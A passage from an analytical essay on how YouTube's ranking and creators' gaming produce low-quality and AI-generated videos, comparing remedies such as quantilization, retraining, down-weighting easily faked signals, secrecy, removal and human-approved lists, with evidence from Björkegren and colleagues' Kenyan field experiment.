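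By June, YouTube was testing a survey in which viewers rate on a five-point scale whether a video seems like AI slop. Such ratings could provide information that clicks and watch time don't. But toddlers can't answer the survey, and adults may mistake human work for AI. Constantin reports complaints from people who make "faceless" videos, in which the creator never appears on camera. They say that YouTube's measures penalise them although they make everything themselves. If they are right, the error is the ranker's own. The complaints don't establish how often this happens, since these creators also compete for views with a large number of AI videos.

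In July, YouTube published clearer guidance on which videos can't earn money, listing generic or repetitive content, unsatisfying or off-putting content, and AI personas that discuss sensitive subjects. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that this was "not a new policy". TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* gives staged animal rescues as an example of off-putting content and explains that YouTube can penalise such a channel whether or not it uses AI.

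In October, NDTV's *153 Songs In 30 Days* (2026) reported that sexually explicit songs, many of them AI-generated, appeared on accounts that its reporters had set up for children under 13. The reporters had searched for terms such as "18+ songs", and the titles and thumbnails were openly sexual, so this was more a failure of YouTube's filter than a successful deception. YouTube also compiled and offered playlists of more than 50 similar songs. Oisin (2026) noted in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* that users still had no way to block AI content on YouTube in mid-November.

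On 4 December, YouTube announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer earn a share of its subscription revenue and that its recommendations would give priority to music made by people. The songs can still earn advertising revenue. These measures apply only to music, not to children's videos, and they would also be hard to evaluate. YouTube is changing what creators earn and how it ranks songs at the same time, so if people hear fewer AI songs in 2027, the drop won't show which change caused it.

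### When the platform makes the videos

YouTube also provides tools for making AI videos, including Google's Veo video models (Engadget, *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue*). More than a million channels a day used these tools in December 2025 (PYMNTS, *YouTube Expands AI's Role in the Creator Economy*). A creator who uses them is still a supplier, because she chooses what to make and publish and may share in the revenue. But YouTube lowers her cost, c, which makes more attempts worthwhile.

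A platform could go further and generate the videos in a feed itself, which would leave no outside supplier to game the ranking. If its software made a thousand videos for a viewer and showed the one with the highest predicted watch time, the platform would be doing both the supplier's search for videos that rank well and the ranker's selection among them.

The earlier example, in which enjoyment rises for the first 50 minutes of viewing and falls to zero at 100, shows how this could go wrong. If no available video can hold a viewer for more than 40 minutes, a ranker that maximises watch time chooses well, because enjoyment is still rising. But a generator that can make a video hold the viewer for 100 minutes will do so, and the viewer ends up with no enjoyment. This is extremal Goodhart, because the platform used its own generator to reach the region where its metric fails, and nobody deceived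 it.

Outsiders could still interfere, for instance by using bots to distort the viewing data. The generator might also reproduce techniques from training videos that people made to suit a ranking. And tying a team's bonus to watch time could produce a cobra effect inside the company. But the platform would choose the training data, the metric and the bonus, so it couldn't blame a bad feed on the people who upload videos.

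Viewer surveys could help such a platform detect the problem if it kept some of the answers out of its training data. Constantin reports a worry that Google will use viewers' ratings of AI slop to train its own video models. A model trained on those ratings would learn to make videos that viewers don't rate as slop, but the videos might be better or their faults might just be harder to notice. The platform couldn't use the same ratings to find out which had happened.

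## Which remedy works for which cause

Platforms usually act before finding out how bad videos reached the tail. Some remedies work whatever the cause, but others help only if the platform has judged the cause correctly.

In 2017, Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of Goodhart's law and proposed different remedies for them. To avoid extremal Goodhart, he advised choosing options that score high on the metric, but not so high that they differ drastically from the cases where people learned to trust it. He had less to offer against adversarial Goodhart. The metric's owner can keep it secret, or can pick a very simple metric and select on it so hard that adversaries have almost no control over what comes top. Garrabrant stressed that he didn't consider the second option a good plan.

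A ranker can't follow all of this advice at once, since it can't select both more and less strongly. A suitable simple metric is also difficult to find. Creators can game even a chronological feed, which ranks only by time of posting, by posting every half hour.

### Milder selection

Quantilization is a precise form of milder selection. The ranker sorts the pool by the metric, keeps the top fraction q and shows an item drawn at random from that fraction. With q = 1, this is a random draw from the whole pool, and with a tiny q it is ordinary strict ranking. No item is more than 1/q times as likely to appear as it would be in a random draw from the whole pool, so

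expected harm ≤ (average harm in the pool) / q

This holds for any kind of harm that can't be negative, and it doesn't require knowing where the metric fails. Suppose a ranker has 1,000 candidate videos for a viewer, one of which is harmful, and draws one at random from the top 100. The harmful video has at most a 1% chance of appearing, even if it has the highest score. A ranker that always picks the highest score would then show it every time. The drawback of drawing at random is that the viewer usually gets a good video instead of the best one.

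Quantilization protects against harmful videos only if suppliers can't easily fill the pool with them. If suppliers add harmful videos until they make up a tenth of the candidates, the limit in this example rises to 100% and rules nothing out. In the earlier flooded-pool example, odd videos went from 2% to 50% of what the mild ranker showed. A platform could draw a channel first and then one of its videos, so that a channel with 10,000 uploads gets no more chances than one with ten. Suppliers would probably respond by opening more channels, as some of the Elsagate producers appear to have done.

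Milder selection can still discourage gaming before a flood starts, because creators have less reason to copy a video that rarely appears. But Hron and colleagues' work on exposure games suggests that creators who face a less strict ranking may all cater to the average taste.

Regularisation has a similar effect when it takes the form of a penalty for being unusual:

score = metric − λ × distance from ordinary content

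Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an odd video has a metric value of 12 and a good ordinary one has 9, a penalty of 4 is enough to put the ordinary one first. This works on a fixed pool, although it also penalises good videos in a new format. But if suppliers make thousands of copies of the odd video, a ranker that treats whatever is common as ordinary would no longer penalise it.

### Retraining on the tail

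If the ranker errs because it has little data on extreme content, the remedy is to collect more. The platform can ask people who watched the highest-scoring videos whether they were glad they did. A hundred answers about one kind of video give the share of satisfied viewers to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to identify a format that most viewers regret watching. The platform can then retrain the ranker on the answers, and the correction should last if creators don't change their videos in response.

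When people do respond to a rule, they change their behaviour again as soon as it is retrained. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a rule that sets each person's payment based on three behaviours. People can change any of these behaviours, but the cost of doing so is ten times higher for half of them than for the rest. The behaviour that best predicts the right payment is also the easiest to fake.

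The rule's average squared error was 0.25 on its training data but 4,198 once people had adapted to it. Retraining removed nearly all the weight from the faked behaviour, so people changed the other two behaviours instead, and the error was 1,491. Retraining again brought back the original weights, with an error of 4,215, and the rule kept alternating between the two sets of weights.

Björkegren and colleagues also computed a rule that anticipates how people will respond. Its error was 6.9 in use but 7.3 on the original training data, where that was about thirty times the standard rule's error. A platform that compared the two rules on past data would therefore choose the standard rule, even though it does worse in use.

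They picked these numbers to show how badly things can go. In simulations based on real data about phone use, about four rounds of retraining came close to the rule that anticipates faking, but further rounds made the results worse again. The results also depend on which data the designer keeps. In a simulation from a version of the work titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), retraining on all earlier rounds instead of only the latest one reduced the error from 3,961 to 626 after one round and to 8.4 after two, compared with 1.9 for the rule that anticipates faking. Retraining can therefore work against gaming, but each round may be slow. Björkegren and colleagues point out that a social media platform could take years to learn that foreign actors had gamed its ranking.

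Standard statistical safeguards don't solve the problem either. LASSO, a common method, shrinks a model's weights and drops the least useful signals so that the model relies less on chance patterns. In another of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, LASSO first dropped the signal that was hard to fake, because the other signal predicted better when nobody was faking.

### Less weight on signals that are easy to fake

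Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, explain why a designer should deliberately underuse a signal that people can manipulate. In their model, each person has a natural level of the signal, which is what the designer wants to know, and a gaming ability. For a video platform, the natural level might be the clicks that a video would get with an honest thumbnail. The designer sees only

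signal = natural level + β × m × gaming ability

and estimates the natural level as β times the signal, plus a constant. Here β is the weight that the designer gives the signal, and m measures how easily people can manipulate it. If the natural level has variance 1 and is unrelated to gaming ability, and the designer chooses the best constant, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + k × β⁴

where k is m² times the variance of gaming ability. The first term is the cost of ignoring part of an informative signal. The second is the error from gaming, which rises steeply because a higher weight both encourages more gaming and gives it more influence on the estimate.

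Frankel and Kartik illustrate their result with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.6. Setting k to 0.875 reproduces these weights and lets us compare the errors.

| How the designer sets the weight | Weight (β) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody games it | 1 | 0.88 |
| Retrains until the weight stops changing | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.6 | 0.27 |

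In this example, retraining captures most of the benefit, and commitment adds a little more but is hard to keep. Once the weight is 0.6, an engineer who analyses the new data will find that a weight of about 0.75 fits better. That advantage would disappear once creators reacted to the change.

Competition adds to the temptation. Frankel and Kartik note that a single bank among many would put itself at a disadvantage by underusing credit data, because borrowers don't adjust their behaviour to that bank alone. They contrast this with websites, which tailor their pages to Google. Many creators likewise make videos specifically for YouTube, so YouTube could benefit from restraint even if its rivals showed none.

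Gaming destroys information in this model only because some people are better at it than others. If every creator raised clicks by the same amount, the order of the videos would stay the same, and k would be 0. If gaming ability rises with quality, gaming can even help the designer. This could happen on a video platform if the creators who make the best videos also make the most enticing thumbnails, as the clickbait game predicts.

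A ranker has to apply the idea differently from a bank, because if clicks are its only signal, multiplying every score by 0.6 leaves the order unchanged. The platform has to either give clicks less weight relative to other signals or make exposure depend less on the score. The second option is again milder selection.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested their approach on 1,557 Kenyans. They installed an app that recorded how participants used their phones, modelled on apps that use such data to grant loans. In some weeks, the app paid participants to change one randomly chosen behaviour, such as the number of texts they sent, which showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In later weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants who used their phones like, for example, a high earner.

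The standard rule for high earners added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule, which allowed for manipulation, added 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text, since people can easily send fewer texts. The researchers randomly varied which rule participants faced and whether they could see it. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over all the characteristics the rules were meant to predict.

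| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changes their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, with the rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, with the rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. The difference in error between the two rules was statistically significant when both were disclosed, but not when both were secret.

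Even the best of these rules predicted poorly, with errors about as large as the average payment. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. The participants didn't make content for other people, so the experiment is evidence about gaming a score but not about how a new ranking changes content. A trial on a video platform would have to measure the quality of what creators make after the ranking changes.

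The robust rule kept some signals that people could fake. Björkegren and colleagues simulated discarding all such signals and found that this made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because an easily faked signal can still contain useful information. *Choosing the Right Weights* gives another reason not to judge signals only by how easily they can be faked, because a signal that is hard to fake may still be noisy or a poor guide to what users value.

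A platform could measure how hard it is for creators to raise each signal. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate how hard it is to manipulate about 60 behaviours. By their estimates, the number of different people who text you is well over a hundred times as hard to manipulate as the number of texts you send. Similarly, the number of different viewers who return to a channel might be harder to fake than the number of clicks, though someone would have to test this.

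Their method can also work on an existing platform, where a rule is already in use, provided the designer varies the rewards at random. Using only one week of data from each person hardly changed the cost estimates. Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper but less reliable. For income, a rule based on such guesses would have achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement, but for intelligence it would have achieved none.

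### Secrecy

Keeping the metric secret can help only against gaming by content creators. It doesn't correct the ranker's own errors and may prolong them, because outsiders have a harder time finding mistakes in a ranker they can't examine.

In Kenya, secrecy worked partly because participants who knew only the target and the reward guessed badly, often changing their behaviour in the wrong direction. When the rule was secret, 61% of the estimated changes went against what it rewarded. When participants could see the rule, 75% went in the rewarded direction. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

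The experiment also protected the secret better than a platform could. Björkegren and colleagues explain that participants who had seen the rule for a characteristic never later faced a secret rule for the same one. Creators on YouTube, by contrast, get view counts for every upload and can see which of their competitors' videos do well. A channel with 10,000 videos has in effect run a large experiment on the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Creators who copy blindly don't need to know the metric at all.

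An unpredictable ranking may also discourage careful creators more than mass producers. Björkegren and colleagues note that someone who dislikes risk has less reason to manipulate a rule they don't fully know. But a creator who spends a week on one video takes a greater risk than a channel that spreads the same effort over thousands of videos.

Secrecy also makes gaming harder, which can lower quality in Immorlica and colleagues' clickbait model. Their case for publishing metrics seems to conflict with the Kenyan result, in which disclosure made decisions less accurate.

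The two results concern different kinds of effort. Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, so the Kenyan participants' effort only distorted the data. Frankel and Kartik also assume that gaming only distorts the data. In the clickbait game, tricks that take little effort let creators put more effort into quality, though users can still end up worse off.

Whether to disclose a signal therefore depends on what creators would do to raise it. If YouTube wants creators to earn good survey ratings, it should tell them so, since in 2012 some creators shortened their videos because they misunderstood the new metric. Publishing the exact list of phrases a clickbait filter looks for would mainly help people avoid those phrases. A platform could reasonably publish its goal and the signals that are hard to fake, and keep the details of its spam detection secret.

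### A better metric

A metric closer to the goal helps with both causes, but not at the same speed. If the ranker alone is at fault, the ranking improves as soon as the new metric takes effect. If suppliers are gaming the old metric, much of the benefit may arrive only after they change what they make, as in the clickbait game. A platform that runs a two-week test and finds little improvement could abandon a metric that would have worked.

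Satisfaction surveys are harder to game than likes, because a creator can beg viewers for likes but can't choose whom the platform surveys. The weak point is the model that predicts ratings for viewers who didn't answer. If viewers who press the like button usually give five stars, the model may learn to predict higher ratings from likes. Begging for likes would then raise a video's predicted rating even if nobody enjoyed it more.

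The platform can check whether the cause is model error or gaming by comparing predicted and actual ratings for each channel. A gap present from the first day of the new metric is probably the model's own error. If the gap opens later, mainly on channels that have changed their videos, gaming is more likely.

### Removal and loss of advertising revenue

Removal can stop mass production only if the platform catches enough videos before they earn anything. If it removes a share r in time, making another video is worthwhile as long as

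(1 − r) × p × R > c

where p × R is a video's average income and c is its cost. For the AI-generated videos in the earlier example, which cost 5 cents and earned 20 cents on average, the platform would have to remove more than 75% to make production unprofitable. Now take a careful creator who spends $50 on a video and earns $60 on average. For her, wrongful removals make production unprofitable once they exceed 17%. A filter with a moderate error rate could thus drive out careful creators while mass producers carry on.

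Taking away advertising revenue weakens the cobra effect but doesn't affect the pill seller. It also leaves the video in the pool, where the ranker can keep showing it.

If the ranker alone is at fault, both measures punish people who did nothing to cause the problem. Removing a few bad videos from a fixed pool cleans up the tail, but new strange videos, uploaded for reasons unrelated to the ranker, can take their place. Removing a good video because it reached the wrong audience also takes it away from the right one. For example, the knife-sharpening lesson on YouTube Kids should have come off the children's app but stayed on YouTube.

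A narrower penalty would depend on the gap between how clickable a video is and how much its viewers value it. The platform in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* has to learn both, and could stop recommending creators whose click rates are far too high for the value viewers get. With little data, an honest creator could look like an offender by chance, so the platform would have to tolerate some clickbait while it collected more data.

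### Lists approved by people

If people have to approve each video before the ranker can show it, strange content is much less likely to get in, regardless of who made it or why. Human approval is also a good way to supply the trustworthy pool that quantilization needs. The ranker can still show an approved video to a child of the wrong age, so reviewers should record which ages each video suits. They also have to approve individual videos rather than whole channels, because a supplier could start with good videos and upload worse ones once its channel is approved.

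This remedy is practical only for small collections because people have to watch every video. If two people each watch 20,000 videos that last ten minutes on average, the work takes about 6,700 hours, or roughly what four people work in a year. That is feasible for a children's app but not for billions of videos. Approval also favours established producers, since newcomers have to wait for someone to watch their work.

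### Choosing a remedy before the cause is known

| Remedy | If the ranker alone is at fault | If suppliers are gaming the ranking | Does the platform need to know the cause first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder selection | Limits the harm but shows fewer of the best items | Makes copying less attractive but fails in a flooded pool | Yes, unless it controls the pool |
| Retraining on the tail | Corrects the error | May work slowly or go round in circles | Yes |
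| A better metric | Helps at once | Helps more once suppliers adapt | No |
| Less weight on easily faked signals | Loses some accuracy | Reduces both gaming and its influence | Usually not |
| Secrecy | Corrects nothing and may hide errors | Hinders people who rely on knowing the metric, but not copyists | Yes |
| Removal or loss of advertising revenue | Punishes people who gamed nothing | Helps if detection is accurate and the penalty outweighs the profit | Yes |
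| Lists approved by people | Keeps out most bad items | Keeps out most bad items | No |

A designer choosing weights seems to risk more error by underestimating gaming than by overestimating it. In the example based on Frankel and Kartik's model, using a weight of 0.6 when nobody is gaming raises the error from 0 to 0.16, while using a weight of 1 when people are gaming raises it from 0.27 to 0.88. In Kenya, the robust rule's expected error was 2% higher than the standard rule's if nobody changed their behaviour, but when people responded to a disclosed rule, the standard rule's error was 12% higher than the robust rule's. These figures would be different on a video platform, but they suggest that modestly reducing the weight of easily faked signals is a sensible precaution.

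With removals, wrongly blaming creators is the more dangerous mistake, because an innocent creator can lose a livelihood while the ranker's error remains. In the case of the 2019 family videos, for example, treating the uploaders as offenders would have punished parents who had never sought a large audience, and YouTube's recommender could have kept recommending similar videos to the same viewers.

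The opposite mistake, treating gaming as an ordinary prediction error, gets worse with time. Each retrained ranker may look accurate on the videos engineers already have, but suppliers keep adding copies. Once there are enough copies, even a milder ranker has little else to show.

When both causes are at work, a platform should change the ranking weights before it removes copies, or at the same time. If it removes thousands of copies but keeps the metric that rewarded them, suppliers still have a reason to upload more. A children's service can also switch to approved videos straight away, since it can reverse that decision more easily than it can win back creators whose channels it wrongly closed.
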